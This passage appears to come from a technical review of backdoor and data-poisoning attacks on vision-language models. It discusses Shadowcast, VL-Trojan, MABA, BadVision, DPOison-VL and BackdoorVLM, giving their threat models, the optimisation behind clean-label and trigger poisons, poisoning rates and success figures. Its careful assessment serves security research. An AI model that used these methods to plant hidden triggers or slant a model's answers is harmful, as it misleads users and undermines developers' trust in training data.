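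The assumption that the attacker lacks the original data is realistic, since many developers publish weights but not data. But the experiments train on one captioning dataset and test on another, which is a fairly small change because all three datasets consist of everyday photographs with short descriptions. An attacker who had only holiday photographs and wanted to tamper with a model for reading medical scans might be much less successful.

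### Why these rates say little about a contributor

A person who contributes examples cannot use any of VLOOD's three changes, because all of them require control of the training program. The difference in how much data each attacker can poison is even bigger. Half of VLOOD's training set was poisoned. A contributor would have to add 665,000 poisoned examples to the LLaVA-1.5 mixture to reach that share, or about 74,000 to reach TrojVLM's 10%. Lyu and colleagues also tested TrojVLM with 5% of the data poisoned and had success rates above 97%, but they did not report results for lower poisoning rates.

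*BackdoorVLM* shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on the poisoning rate below that point. One of its attacks has a goal similar to TrojVLM's, which is to make the model answer normally but append text the attacker chose. With an image patch as the trigger and the ordinary loss, this worked on 95.5% of triggered inputs when 5% of LLaVA-1.5's training examples were poisoned, but never worked at about 1%. A success rate measured at 10% or 50% therefore does not necessarily apply to an attacker who controls a fraction of a percent of the data, even with the same kind of trigger.

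The leak in VLOOD's first experiment, where the phrase appeared everywhere, is also not a problem for a contributor whose few poisoned examples are mixed with many clean ones. With about 1% of the data poisoned, the text triggers in *BackdoorVLM* rarely leaked this way, even with the ordinary loss. The large share of poisoned data probably caused much of VLOOD's leak, perhaps together with the small training set.

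TrojVLM and VLOOD show that a dishonest publisher can put a reliable backdoor in a model while keeping its ordinary answers good. Both retrain little more than the connector, and VLOOD uses a few thousand public examples. These results matter to anyone who downloads a tuned model from an unknown account. They are much weaker evidence about the risk to a developer who starts from a trusted model and worries about a merged dataset.

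### An attacker who supplies only the encoder

Liu and Zhang assume an attacker who knows less about the victim than the attacker in Lyu and colleagues' work. Their attacker has a public vision encoder and some images, but does not know which model developers will build on the encoder or how people will use that model. The attack works because developers reuse encoders to avoid the expense of training one, and often freeze them, so a backdoor in the encoder survives the victim's own instruction tuning.

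BadVision's trigger is noise too faint for people to see. The attacker first adjusts the noise so that adding it to a picture moves the picture's features toward those of a chosen target picture. The attacker then retrains the encoder to move them the rest of the way, while penalising any change in its features for ordinary pictures. Because the noise already moves the features partway, the weights need to change less, which makes the tampering harder to detect. The encoder also learns to ignore other noise patterns, because one detection method searches for small patterns that give all pictures similar features.

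A vision-language model built on this encoder describes a triggered picture as if it were the target, and can repeat the mistake throughout a conversation. Liu and Zhang report success rates above 99%. They also argue that data poisoning cannot achieve the same effect. They tried two existing poisoning attacks on CLIP encoders and measured the similarity between the features of triggered pictures and those of the target, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The largest increase was from 0.232 to 0.265.

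That result is about the encoder's features, but an attacker can produce much the same visible behaviour without changing the encoder. In *BackdoorVLM*, the researchers froze LLaVA-1.5's encoder and poisoned about 1% of the instruction data, using a pattern blended over the whole picture as the trigger. The tuned model then treated 93.8% of triggered pictures as the target picture, because the connector and language model had learned to respond to the trigger that way. This kind of backdoor stays in the model trained on the poisoned data, whereas an altered encoder can carry its backdoor into every model that uses it.

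*BackdoorVLM* also tested BadVision, which succeeded only 52.7% of the time. But the test used a standard patch as the trigger instead of the specially fitted noise that is central to the method, so it is not a fair replication of the result above 99%.

An attacker's main difficulty in practice would be getting developers to use the altered encoder. A developer who wants CLIP can download it from OpenAI and has little reason to take a copy from a stranger. Publishing a finished vision-language model that contains the altered encoder might work better, and Liu and Zhang also mention this route. The argument that models inherit the encoder's altered behavior also assumes that developers freeze the encoder, which the Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL teams did not do.

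### Knowing the model, or guessing

A white-box attacker knows the whole target model, including its weights, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows none of it. These terms come mostly from research on attacks against finished models, where a black-box attacker can still send the model questions and study its answers. A data-level attacker often can't query the target, because it doesn't exist yet when the attacker writes the examples. Instead, the attacker usually designs the poison on a surrogate model and hopes it also works on the real target.

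In Shadowcast's grey-box setting, the attacker has access only to the target's vision encoder. VL-Trojan's main result also assumes access to the encoder. For Shadowcast's black-box setting, Xu and colleagues designed the poisoned images with one open model and tested them on another.

This is probably the most realistic assumption in the table. Many developers use the same few public encoders, and papers usually say which. VL-Trojan targets OpenFlamingo, whose three sizes have different language models but the same CLIP encoder, so an attacker would not need to guess which size the victim will choose. The encoder is harder to guess when a developer trains a new one, as LLaVA-OneVision-2 did, or continues to train an old one.

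Researchers use the labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, list Shadowcast under all three, while Xu and colleagues, who developed it, claim only grey-box and black-box. Jain and colleagues add white-box because they count access to the training data as a kind of white-box access, which confuses what the attacker can change with what the attacker knows. In the MABA paper, "black-box" instead means that the attacker does not know what inputs users will give the model.

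Jain and colleagues also classify 65 works by the attacker's access: 36 are black-box, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 mixed. These figures are weak evidence about poisoning, since only 11 of the works concern attacks during training.

### Later users, human checks and convenient goals

A backdoor works only if someone shows the trigger to the finished model. The attacker must therefore either use the model personally or get pictures or questions containing the trigger to other users. Trigger-free poisoning requires neither step.

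Most experiments also test the backdoor on pictures much like those in the training data. The MABA team tested what happens when the attacker wrongly assumes the pictures will be similar. They trained OpenFlamingo on pictures that an image generator had redrawn in an expressionist style, then tested it on ordinary photographs. A standard patch trigger worked only 7.7% of the time, while a pattern blended over the whole picture worked 99.2% of the time. A good result for the patch on familiar pictures would therefore have been misleading.

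Whether poisoned examples must look normal depends on who handles the data. Xu and colleagues require clean-label poison, meaning examples whose image and text appear to match. They argue that instruction data usually get more care than the huge datasets used for pretraining, so a mismatched example is more likely to stand out. This assumption is sensible for a small dataset that people have read through, but an attacker might not need to be as careful with merged collections of millions of examples.

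The other data-level attacks do not meet this standard. When the MABA team compared older attacks, they trained the model to respond "banana", and a reviewer would surely wonder why so many unrelated pictures had that answer. One of the TrojVLM phrases was a boast that the attack had succeeded. Such responses are convenient because a program can count them exactly, but a real attacker would want something users might believe, such as a false claim about a product, which is harder to score and perhaps harder to teach. In *BackdoorVLM*, the text triggers that made LLaVA-1.5 refuse every time worked only 53 to 73% of the time when the goal was to replace one concept with another.

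### Attacks that need two parts

The threat models so far have a single attacker. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attack whose name suggests that several of a large collection's many suppliers might each provide a harmless-looking piece. The two pieces are a wrapper program, which prepares the model's input and processes its output, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. A hidden rule in the wrapper runs only if a marker in the wrapper's code and the wrapper's own text both match coded values in the settings file. The rule then changes the finished answer, for instance by adding a line at the start. The researchers tested the attack on fifteen text and vision-language systems.

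Arif and colleagues assume that one malicious developer publishes both files, so their experiment does not test whether independent suppliers could combine their parts. The attack leaves the weights and training data unchanged, so it is not data poisoning. The researchers also assume that a secret key reaches the running system separately from the published files. A victim who only downloads the two files would not have the key, and the hidden rule would never run. The attacker therefore needs some influence over how the victim sets up the system, which is a demanding requirement because the researchers also assume that the attacker cannot run arbitrary code there.

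The training loss is a sum over examples and doesn't depend on who wrote them. Ten accounts that contribute ten poisoned examples each would therefore have the same effect as one account that contributes the same hundred, provided all of them end up in the training set. Splitting the examples across accounts could still help the attacker, because a reviewer who checks each contributor separately would find fewer per account. None of the six attacks in the table was tested with examples split across accounts.

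### Changing the assumptions changes the result

*Meta-Research on Backdoors* (April 2026) reviews 16 papers on backdoors in models that combine images and text, and describes how assumptions about the attacker have become more varied over time. Early work on image classifiers assumed an attacker who poisoned 5 to 10% of a small, tidy dataset. In later work, some attackers have full access to the pretraining data, some can change only the instruction data, and some tamper with the model after training. Only a quarter of the 16 papers explicitly justify their threat model, and fewer than a fifth test robustness outside it. Fourteen used custom datasets that do not overlap with those of the others.

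The review's sample is small, and its classification of attacks is sometimes unreliable. It places MABA among attacks on models like CLIP, although MABA targets instruction tuning. It discusses VLOOD under attacks that work at test time or without a trigger, although VLOOD retrains the model and uses a visible patch. Its exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but its complaint about mismatched assumptions is easy to confirm.

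The success rates reported for Shadowcast in the VLOOD paper and *BackdoorVLM* don't show how well it does the task Xu and colleagues designed it for. In the VLOOD paper, it has a 100% success rate at making BLIP-2 insert a fixed phrase into captions of triggered pictures. The original attack has neither a trigger nor a fixed phrase, so Lyu and colleagues must have tested some adaptation of it. In *BackdoorVLM*, its success rate is 0%, but the goal there was to replace one concept with another from an unrelated category. Xu and colleagues had built the attack for concepts that are fairly close, such as two politicians or two dashboard warning lights.

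## How can poisoned examples that look normal change what a model says?

A few dozen photographs of salad, each with a caption praising the salad, can teach a model to call hamburgers healthy if someone has first altered the photographs' pixels in a particular way. Each pair still looks like a normal training example. Xu and colleagues showed this with Shadowcast, the first attack to change a vision-language model's answers about ordinary pictures without using a trigger.

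### Giving a salad the features of a hamburger

The attacker picks two concepts. Concept A is what users will show the model, such as hamburgers, and concept B is what the model should describe instead, such as healthy food. The attacker starts from a picture of B, called x_B, and looks for an altered version x_P that solves this problem:

minimise ‖F(x_P) − F(x_A)‖₂ while keeping ‖x_P − x_B‖∞ ≤ ε

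F is the vision encoder and x_A is a picture of A. The first expression is the distance between the two pictures' features. The second is the largest change to any single colour value. Xu and colleagues set the limit ε at 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. A person still sees a salad, but the encoder's output is close to its output for a hamburger.

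Such small changes can move the features a long way because a picture contains so many values. A colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688. Suppose one feature were a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size. Random changes would mostly cancel out, but if the attacker chose the direction of every change to raise the sum, the sum would move about 580 times (√338,688) as far. A real encoder is more complicated than a sum, but anyone with a copy can calculate which way to change each value, make a small change, and repeat.

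The text paired with the altered picture describes B truthfully, which makes the pair a clean-label poison. An ordinary caption might list the vegetables without mentioning health, so Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each caption to stress the concept.

During instruction tuning, the frozen encoder turns the altered picture of salad into hamburger-like features. The language model receives only those features, and training makes it more likely to respond to them with a text about healthy food. When a user later uploads a picture of a real hamburger, the encoder produces similar features and the model writes a similar text. Adversarial mislabeling instead pairs a picture that looks like a hamburger with a text about salad.

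The argument depends on the encoder staying the same. If the developer trains the encoder too, it may learn to tell the altered salad images from real hamburger images. Xu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 only with a frozen encoder.

### Fifty examples among 3,500

Xu and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 detailed image descriptions and added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs. Two of their four tasks were label attacks, which were meant to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in one case and mistake a car's check-engine light for its low-fuel light in the other. They tested each attack on 200 new pictures of its subject (Trump or the check-engine light) and counted an answer as a success if it gave the intended wrong name without also giving the correct one.

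With 30 poisoned pairs, the attack's success rate was above 60%. With more than 50, it was over 95% for the politicians and over 80% for the warning lights. Scores on two general question-answering benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

The poisoned texts were descriptions, while the test prompts were questions, such as who the person was. The model had therefore learned something about the pictures that carried over from descriptions to questions. The attack also worked with three differently worded prompts for each task, none of which appeared in the training data.

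The researchers compared the poisoned models with one tuned on the clean examples alone. A stricter comparison would add the same pictures of Biden and the same texts but leave the pixels unaltered, to measure how much of the effect comes from training on 50 examples about Biden. Later work on a different kind of training included a similar control, and its results suggest that the pixel changes matter most.

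How normal the pictures look is also less certain than the success rates. Xu and colleagues say that people cannot see the poison, but they support this with example pictures and the limit on pixel changes, not by testing whether people can pick out the altered pictures. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports visible noise in pictures made with Shadowcast, especially in plain backgrounds. However, it gives the size of the changes in its comparison as 0.1. If that means a tenth of the brightness range, it is about three times Xu and colleagues' limit, which could explain the noise.

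A reviewer might also notice the texts, because dozens of descriptions praising the vitamins and fibre in a lunch read more like advertising than ordinary captions, even though they match their pictures.

### Persuasion attacks

The other two tasks were persuasion attacks, in which the model gives a misleading account of a picture instead of a wrong name. One was the junk-food task, with pictures of hamburgers and fries. The other made the model describe children playing video games as doing something good for their physical health. Successful answers could be worded in different ways, so GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer agreed with the attacker's claim. Its judgments matched those of human evaluators 99% of the time.

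Asked whether a hamburger and fries were healthy, one poisoned model answered yes and listed fresh tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. Another answer mentioned broccoli. The model had learned the contents of the salad pictures along with the judgement about health, as one would expect if it treats the two kinds of picture as alike. A user who sees no broccoli on the plate may not believe the rest of the answer.

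The success rate for the video-game test overstates the poison's effect, because the model tuned only on clean data already called the games good for physical health in about half of the test pictures. A success rate of 90% would therefore be a gain of only about 40 percentage points. The question was also leading, since it asked whether the activity was good for physical health.

Eleven people rated answers from a clean model and from models trained with 50 and 100 poisoned pairs, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it fitted the picture. They were told not to mark answers down for being false. The poisoned models' answers stayed coherent, but their fit to the picture dropped slightly in the junk-food task, perhaps because of the invented vegetables. Nobody measured whether the answers changed readers' minds, so "persuasion" here describes the attacker's aim.

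### Other encoders, cropping and compression

For the black-box tests, Xu and colleagues made the poisoned pictures with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2, two other open models, and used them to poison LLaVA-1.5. Success rates were lower overall but still rose with the number of poisoned pairs, except in the junk-food task with pictures made using MiniGPT-v2. The attack probably works across models because encoders trained on similar data respond to some of the same pixel patterns.

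Ordinary image processing did not reliably remove the poison. All four attacks still worked when the developer randomly resized and cropped the training pictures, and they worked better if the attacker had allowed for cropping in advance. Three of the four still worked after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space. The attacker could improve most of these results by simulating the compression while making the poisoned pictures.

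### Why did the same attack score zero?

Shadowcast had a 0% success rate on both LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL in *BackdoorVLM*. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to the distance between the two concepts used, a car and a banana.

This is plausible because, if two pictures are very different, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps may move the features only part of the way from one to the other. The model would then learn to say "banana" for in-between features that no photograph of a car produces. But the benchmark does not report how close the features came, and its experiment differed from the original in several other ways.

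| | Original experiment | BackdoorVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Four pairs, such as one politician for another | A banana for a car |
| Clean examples | 3,500 detailed descriptions | 20,000 captions, questions and dialogues |
| Poisoned examples | 5 to 200 | About 200 |
| What the training changes | Low-rank adapters on the language model | All weights of the language model and connector |
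| Passes through the data | One | Two |
| What counts as success | The answer names B and not A | The answer says "banana" in place of "car" |

Too little poison is an unlikely explanation, since 200 examples is four times the number that gave over 95% in the original. The clean data may matter more. The benchmark's 20,000 examples come from collections of everyday photographs, where cars are common, so the model probably had many correct examples of cars to learn from. For the car-and-banana task, the benchmark also kept extra, correctly labelled pictures of cars so that a backdoor would appear only with its trigger. These pictures help an attack that has a trigger but work against a trigger-free one, which has to make the model wrong about ordinary cars. The benchmark's description does not make clear whether the Shadowcast test included them.

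Guo and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea that distance between concepts explains everything. They compared their own attack with Shadowcast, which they used to make models say "dog" when a picture contains a person. With 5% of the data poisoned, Shadowcast succeeded 56 to 58% of the time in captioning and 63 to 66% in question answering, across four models that included Qwen2.5-VL. A person and a dog are closer than a car and a banana, but further apart than two presidents. However, they tested Shadowcast on pictures with a trigger and classed it as an attack that changes the text labels. Neither matches the original Shadowcast, and they do not explain how they adapted it.

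The CBV attack combines clean-label poison with a trigger. An image generator redraws part of an ordinary picture to give it some features of a picture containing the trigger, and the caption stays the same. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time even for pairs as different as car and jellyfish or piano and cactus. Clean-label examples can therefore link very different concepts, at least when a trigger sets the poisoned cases apart from ordinary ones.

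Together, the two Shadowcast results suggest that the attack works well when the two concepts are similar and the clean data contain little about concept A. The zero result shows that it does not work for every pair of concepts and dataset. Nobody has yet varied these two conditions separately. A good start would be to run the Trump-to-Biden task with the benchmark's 20,000 examples, or to test whether the attack can make a model identify cars as trucks.

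### Poisoning one's own photographs

People can also use small pixel changes to stop a model from learning about them. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP²-VL*, consider someone who collects a person's photographs from social media and tunes a model on them and on the person's name, belongings and relationships. Anyone who then shows the model a new photograph of that person could learn these details. After such training, LLaVA-1.5 identified people in new photographs 94% of the time in their tests.

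DP²-VL alters each photograph before its owner posts it, with the same limit of 8 steps per colour value. Shadowcast moves a picture's features toward those of another concept, whereas DP²-VL moves them toward the opposite of their original values. If z is the list of features after the connector, the target is −z, scaled to a standard length. The model then learns to associate the person's name with features that ordinary photographs of that person do not produce.

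When the owner had protected every photograph, identification fell to about 2%. Partial protection did much less:

| Share of photographs protected | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 94.0% |
| 20% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 58.6% |
| 80% | 50.7% |
| All | 2.1% |

These figures are for general prompts that ask for a description. With more pointed questions, the model still identified 7% of people when all the photographs were protected and 66% when four-fifths of them were.

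Shadowcast, by contrast, succeeded with 50 poisoned pairs among 3,500 clean ones. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because most of the 3,500 clean descriptions presumably had nothing to do with Donald Trump, so little in the data contradicted the poison. In the photograph experiment, every unprotected picture showed the person the model was supposed not to learn about. This result makes it more likely that correct pictures of cars contributed to Shadowcast's failure in the benchmark, but the two methods differ too much for it to prove this.

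It also limits the protection's practical value, since friends and employers post photographs too. The person tuning the model can weaken the protection further by processing the pictures first. With every photograph protected, a strong blur raised identification from 2% to 32%, and heavy JPEG compression raised it to 24%. Miao and colleagues also showed that the method works on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but they altered the photographs separately for each model, and an owner who posts a photograph cannot know which model somebody will later tune on it.

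### Does it work on newer models?

In the most recent test of trigger-free poisoning, *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) used current open models but poisoned preference training, which often follows instruction tuning. Each preference example contains a picture, a question and two responses, one marked as better. The loss falls as the model gives the marked response more probability relative to the other.

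Jian and Yang's poisoned examples are correct in every part a reviewer would check. One might show a blue car, ask for its colour, and mark "blue" as a better answer than "red". But the altered pixels make the trained model call red cars blue. Jian and Yang also reused the pictures of Trump and Biden from Shadowcast, and in a third task they aimed to make the model call a red traffic light green.

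To make the pictures, they replaced feature matching with gradient matching. Let M be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over ordinary pictures of red cars. Training on the poison shifts the weights by −η·g_P, where g_P is the gradient of the poisoned examples' loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and η is the step size. If g_M is the gradient of M, the poison changes M by roughly

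ΔM ≈ −η ⟨g_M, g_P⟩

The product in angle brackets is large when the two gradients point the same way. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the blue car until the gradients align, so that each training step on a blue car also makes the model less likely to call red cars red. The attacker is optimizing the effect of training directly, rather than making two pictures look alike to the encoder as in feature matching. This requires the whole starting model, not just the encoder, but anyone can download an open model's weights.

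The table gives success rates on Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model of that family in the experiment. The poisoned pairs equaled 2% of the clean data (about 250 pairs) for the first and third tasks and 5% for the second.

| How the pixels changed | Trump as Biden | Red car as blue | Red light as green |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Feature matching, as in Shadowcast | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
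| Gradient matching | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

The first row is the control that the original Shadowcast comparison lacked. Truthful examples about Biden or blue cars had almost no effect when the pixel changes were random, so the designed pixel changes account for nearly all of the effect.

The second row counts against feature matching, but it does not show that Shadowcast fails on new models, because Jian and Yang changed both the model and the kind of training, and either could be responsible. They suggest that preferences between responses depend on finer distinctions than labels do. Qwen3-VL's design may also contribute, because it passes features from the encoder's middle layers to the language model. A picture that matches a hamburger only in the encoder's final output could still resemble a salad in those earlier features.

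Gradient matching also worked on Shadowcast's junk-food task. With 2% poison it succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen3-VL-2B and 87% on the 8-billion-parameter version. On InternVL3.5-8B, a model from another family, it succeeded 48.5% of the time with 2% poison and 73.5% with 5%.

These rates apply when the attacker knows exactly which model the developer will start from. When Jian and Yang made the pictures on Qwen3-VL-2B and used them to poison three other models, the Trump-to-Biden attack succeeded only 12.5 to 20.5% of the time, and the traffic-light attack 41 to 59%. JPEG compression also kept success on the car task low, even with more poison. Trigger-free poisoning is possible in current open models, but the evidence comes from preference training, and none of these studies repeats the original Shadowcast experiment on a model as new as Qwen3-VL.

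## How does a model learn a hidden trigger when much of it is frozen?

A frozen vision encoder cannot learn to detect a new trigger, so the rest of the model can react to a trigger only if it changes the encoder's output features. This makes an image backdoor harder to plant through instruction tuning. VL-Trojan was an early attempt to overcome this problem. Liang and colleagues tested it on OpenFlamingo, an open copy of DeepMind's Flamingo model. Instruction tuning changes only the layers that carry image information from OpenFlamingo's vision encoder to its language model, both of which stay frozen.

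### Two answers for nearly the same features

Suppose the training data contain a photograph of a beach with the response "a beach", and the same photograph with a small patch in one corner and the response "a banana". If the encoder gives both versions nearly the same features, the two examples push the trainable layers to give different responses to nearly the same input. Liang and colleagues plotted the features of clean and triggered pictures and found that they overlapped heavily when the encoder was frozen but separated into two groups when it was trained.

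A simplified calculation shows why the overlap matters. Let z be a picture's features and Δ the change that the trigger makes to them. Suppose the trainable part computes a score w · z, where w is a list of weights, and the model says "banana" when the score is positive. The trigger then changes the score by

w · (z + Δ) − w · z = w · Δ

For a clean score of −5 and a triggered score of +5, w · Δ has to be 10. If Δ has a length of 5, weights with a length of 2 are enough, but if Δ has a length of only 0.05, the weights need a length of 200. Training would take many steps to reach such large weights, and they would also magnify ordinary differences between pictures, so some clean pictures would set off the backdoor.

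Real models are more complicated, but the calculation suggests that a frozen encoder makes an image backdoor harder but still possible to train. The later MABA experiments support this. Liang and colleagues poisoned 10% of OpenFlamingo's training examples, and all the older image triggers they tried worked more than 76% of the time.

### A trigger that the encoder already separates

VL-Trojan fits the trigger to the encoder. An attacker with a copy of the encoder searches for a patch that moves pictures' features far from their original values, which makes Δ large. The patch should also give all triggered pictures similar features, so the model can learn one rule for all of them. These features then resemble the separate group that forms when the encoder trains on poisoned data.

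In VL-Trojan, Liang and colleagues poisoned 116 examples, or 0.5% of a set of image descriptions, with both an image patch and a text trigger in the instructions. The tuned model gave the attacker's response for 99.82% of triggered test pictures. A standard patch without a text trigger succeeded 37.3% of the time, and a pattern blended over the whole picture 30.7%. VL-Trojan's patch alone reached 99.94%, so the text trigger does not explain the difference. Caption quality on clean pictures was the same as without an attack.

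The backdoor also carried over to a different task. When the training examples asked the model to spot differences between two pictures, the trigger still worked on 99.98% of pictures in a captioning test.

To find out which property of the patch mattered, the researchers halved the poisoning rate to 0.25% and tested the parts separately:

| Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard patch | 0.7% |
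| Patch fitted only to make triggered pictures similar to one another | 16.6% |
| Patch fitted only to separate triggered pictures from clean ones | 89.0% |
| Patch fitted for both | 96.7% |
| Text trigger alone | 1.0% |
| Patch fitted for both, with text trigger | 97.9% |

Most of the effect came from separating triggered pictures from clean ones, as the explanation predicts. Making triggered pictures similar to one another helped little on its own, probably because similar pictures can still lie among the clean ones.

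OpenFlamingo can take a few worked examples in its prompt. Adding up to four clean ones weakened the older attacks but had little effect on VL-Trojan, which fits the same explanation. Clean examples can restore the normal answer when a triggered picture has almost the same features as a clean one, but they have less influence when the features are clearly different.

VL-Trojan's advantage over older attacks is less certain than its own success rate. In the 2024 preprint, VL-Trojan succeeded 99.82% of the time and the standard patch 37.3%, a lead of 62.52 percentage points. The 2025 journal version by Liang and colleagues reports a lead of only 15.68 points. If VL-Trojan still succeeded nearly every time, its closest competitor must have reached about 84%. Older triggers may therefore work much better against a frozen encoder than the preprint suggested, depending on how the experimenter sets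 them up.

The length of the response the attacker wants also matters. When Liang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the examples, the success rate tended to fall as the target response grew from one word to six. Success rates measured with a single object's name as the target may therefore be too optimistic for attacks that need a whole sentence.

### What if the attacker guesses the wrong encoder?

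A patch fitted to one encoder may have little effect on another. Liang and colleagues treated OpenFlamingo's version of CLIP as unknown and attacked the model with patches made using three other versions. Two of the patches succeeded about 1% of the time and the third 64.6%. When they added a text trigger, all three combinations succeeded at least 97.7% of the time.

The text trigger probably accounts for most of this black-box attack's apparent strength. In the MABA experiments, a short text trigger worked more than 99% of the time on OpenFlamingo at the same poisoning rate of 0.5%, without any image trigger. The black-box experiment has no run with the text trigger alone at that rate. The text alone had failed at 0.25%, so the poisoning rate clearly matters.

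Text triggers depend less on the image encoder because they bypass it and go directly to the language model. Liang and colleagues chose a text trigger of only a few characters that would make the instruction as different as possible from the clean version.

### When users' pictures and questions differ

The MABA experiment with pictures redrawn in an expressionist style was part of a larger 2025 study of how well backdoors work on inputs unlike the training data. Liang and colleagues made six altered versions of an instruction set. An image generator redrew the pictures in two of them, one in the expressionist style and the other in a muted, detailed style. A language model lengthened or shortened the questions in two more versions, and the answers in the last two. The researchers trained OpenFlamingo on these versions with poison in 5% of the examples, then tested the backdoors on ordinary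 photographs. They compared ten older attacks, though not every attack in every test.

Changes to the pictures weakened the attack most. After training on the muted pictures, the standard patch worked only 14.3% of the time on ordinary photographs in the COCO collection, while the whole-picture pattern worked 98.4% of the time. Training on the expressionist pictures gave similar results for these two triggers. However, a pattern of gradual changes across the picture worked 51.5% of the time after training on expressionist pictures and only 1% after training on muted ones.

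The standard patch failed only under rather extreme conditions. When Liang and colleagues mixed enough of the original photographs back in to make up 2% of the training set, the patch's success rate rose from 7.7% to 87.6% for the expressionist style and from 14.3% to 44.5% for the muted one. A developer who merges a stranger's dataset with ordinary photographs might therefore enable a backdoor that would have failed with the stranger's data alone.

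Rewording the questions had little effect on text triggers made of unusual characters, which seldom occur in ordinary questions. A trigger consisting of a particular writing style was much less reliable. Changing the length of the answers did not weaken most attacks and strengthened some.

#### The generalisation score

To compare attacks, Liang and colleagues defined a score that should be close to 1 if an attack works as well on users' data as on the attacker's, and close to 0 if it stops working. With a for the success rate on the attacker's data and u for the rate on users' data, the published formula is

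score = min[1 + (a − u) / max(a, u), 1]

The sign appears to be wrong, because an attack that has almost stopped working on users' data can get a perfect score. Suppose an attack succeeds 99% of the time on the attacker's data and 7.68% of the time on users' data. The fraction is (99 − 7.68) / 99 ≈ 0.92, so the expression inside the brackets begins with 1.92, and the minimum reduces it to 1.

With u − a in place of a − u, the same numbers give 1 − 0.92 ≈ 0.08. The standard patch's actual success rate on users' data was 7.68%, and the paper reports its score as 0.08, so the researchers probably used the correct sign in their calculations. (The 99% is assumed, but anything above about 91% gives the same rounded score.) Liang and colleagues' 2024 preprint also has the wrong sign.

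Even with the sign corrected, the score measures only what fraction of an attack's success rate survives. An attack that falls from 10% to 9% scores 0.90, while one that falls from 99% to 80% scores 0.81, though the second is still far more dangerous. The score is useful only alongside the success rates.

#### Covering the evidence for the right answer

In the MABA attack, the attacker estimates which parts of a picture best support the correct answer, then blends the trigger into those parts. This weakens the evidence for the correct answer and makes the trigger more prominent. A version called MABA* also marks important words in the question.

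Liang and colleagues report that MABA raised the average generalisation score from 0.318 for a standard patch to 0.682, which they describe as a gain of 36.4%. But the six scores behind each average, from three models and two picture styles, give 0.267 and 0.612. The gain is still large but uneven. On BLIP-2, MABA scored 0.21 and 0.26, while the standard patch scored 0.94 in one of the two tests. The old whole-picture pattern did better than MABA, averaging about 0.98 across all six tests. The researchers prefer MABA because they consider that pattern easier to notice.

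Their headline result is a 97% success rate with 0.2% of the data poisoned. It comes from a more realistic mixture of 350,000 examples, so the attacker needed about 700 poisoned ones. The detailed results from Liang and colleagues vary around that figure:

| Trigger, at a poisoning rate of 0.2% | COCO photographs | Flickr30K photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MABA* (image and text) | 99.98% | 100% |
| Whole-picture pattern | 99.5% | 98.8% |
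| MABA (image only) | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| Standard patch | 81.3% | 64.9% |

The image-only version thus falls slightly short of 97%, and the whole-picture pattern does better without MABA's extra steps. Developers may find it more worrying that such a simple, well-known trigger works this well in a large, varied dataset.

### Text triggers and image triggers

*BackdoorVLM* tested text and image triggers under the same conditions, so the two can be compared directly. It tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, and kept the vision encoder frozen in the main tests. The training data contained 20,000 clean examples plus either 200 poisoned ones (roughly 1%) or 1,000 (roughly 5%).

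The benchmark has five goals. The model should refuse to answer, add a chosen text to its normal answer, name one concept instead of another, or describe a particular target picture whatever the user shows it. The fifth goal is a safety bypass, which the benchmark calls jailbreak. The table gives attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 for one text trigger and two kinds of image trigger:

| Goal | Text trigger, 1% poison | Whole-picture pattern, 1% | Small patch, 1% | Small patch, 5% |
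|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% | 97.3% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Added text | 100% | 93.5% | 0% | 95.5% |
| Jailbreak | 99.7% | 95.4% | 32.3% | 97.1% |
| Another concept | 73.0% | 70.2% | 17.1% | 64.8% |
| Target picture | 98.4% | 93.8% | 0.6% | 59.5% |

The small patch essentially failed at 1% for every goal. Its 32.3% rate for jailbreak is below the untouched model's rate, and when the goal was to name another concept, the model already did so for 11.2% of pictures without the patch. At 5%, the patch worked well for three of the five goals. A second set of runs at 5% gave results within seven percentage points of the first set.

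More training can partly make up for less poisoned data. When the researchers kept the poisoning rate at 1% but trained for up to five passes through the data, the model began to respond to the patch for goals such as refusal. The patch remained unreliable for goals that depend on what the picture shows, and too much training made the model's normal answers worse.

Results for text triggers were nearly the same on Qwen2.5-VL as on LLaVA-1.5, except when the goal was to name another concept. Image triggers were less consistent. The whole-picture pattern produced refusals 64.3% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 97.3% on LLaVA-1.5, and added the chosen text only 29.9% of the time.

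*BackdoorVLM* attributes the strength of text triggers to the models' greater sensitivity to written instructions. A simpler explanation, which may also be true, is that a rare word reaches the language model as a distinct token, while a small patch may be lost in the frozen encoder, which was never trained to preserve it. The benchmark does not distinguish between these explanations. The difference between text and image triggers matters in practice because an attacker can post a picture containing a trigger for other people to use, but usually has little control over the questions they type.

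#### Combined triggers

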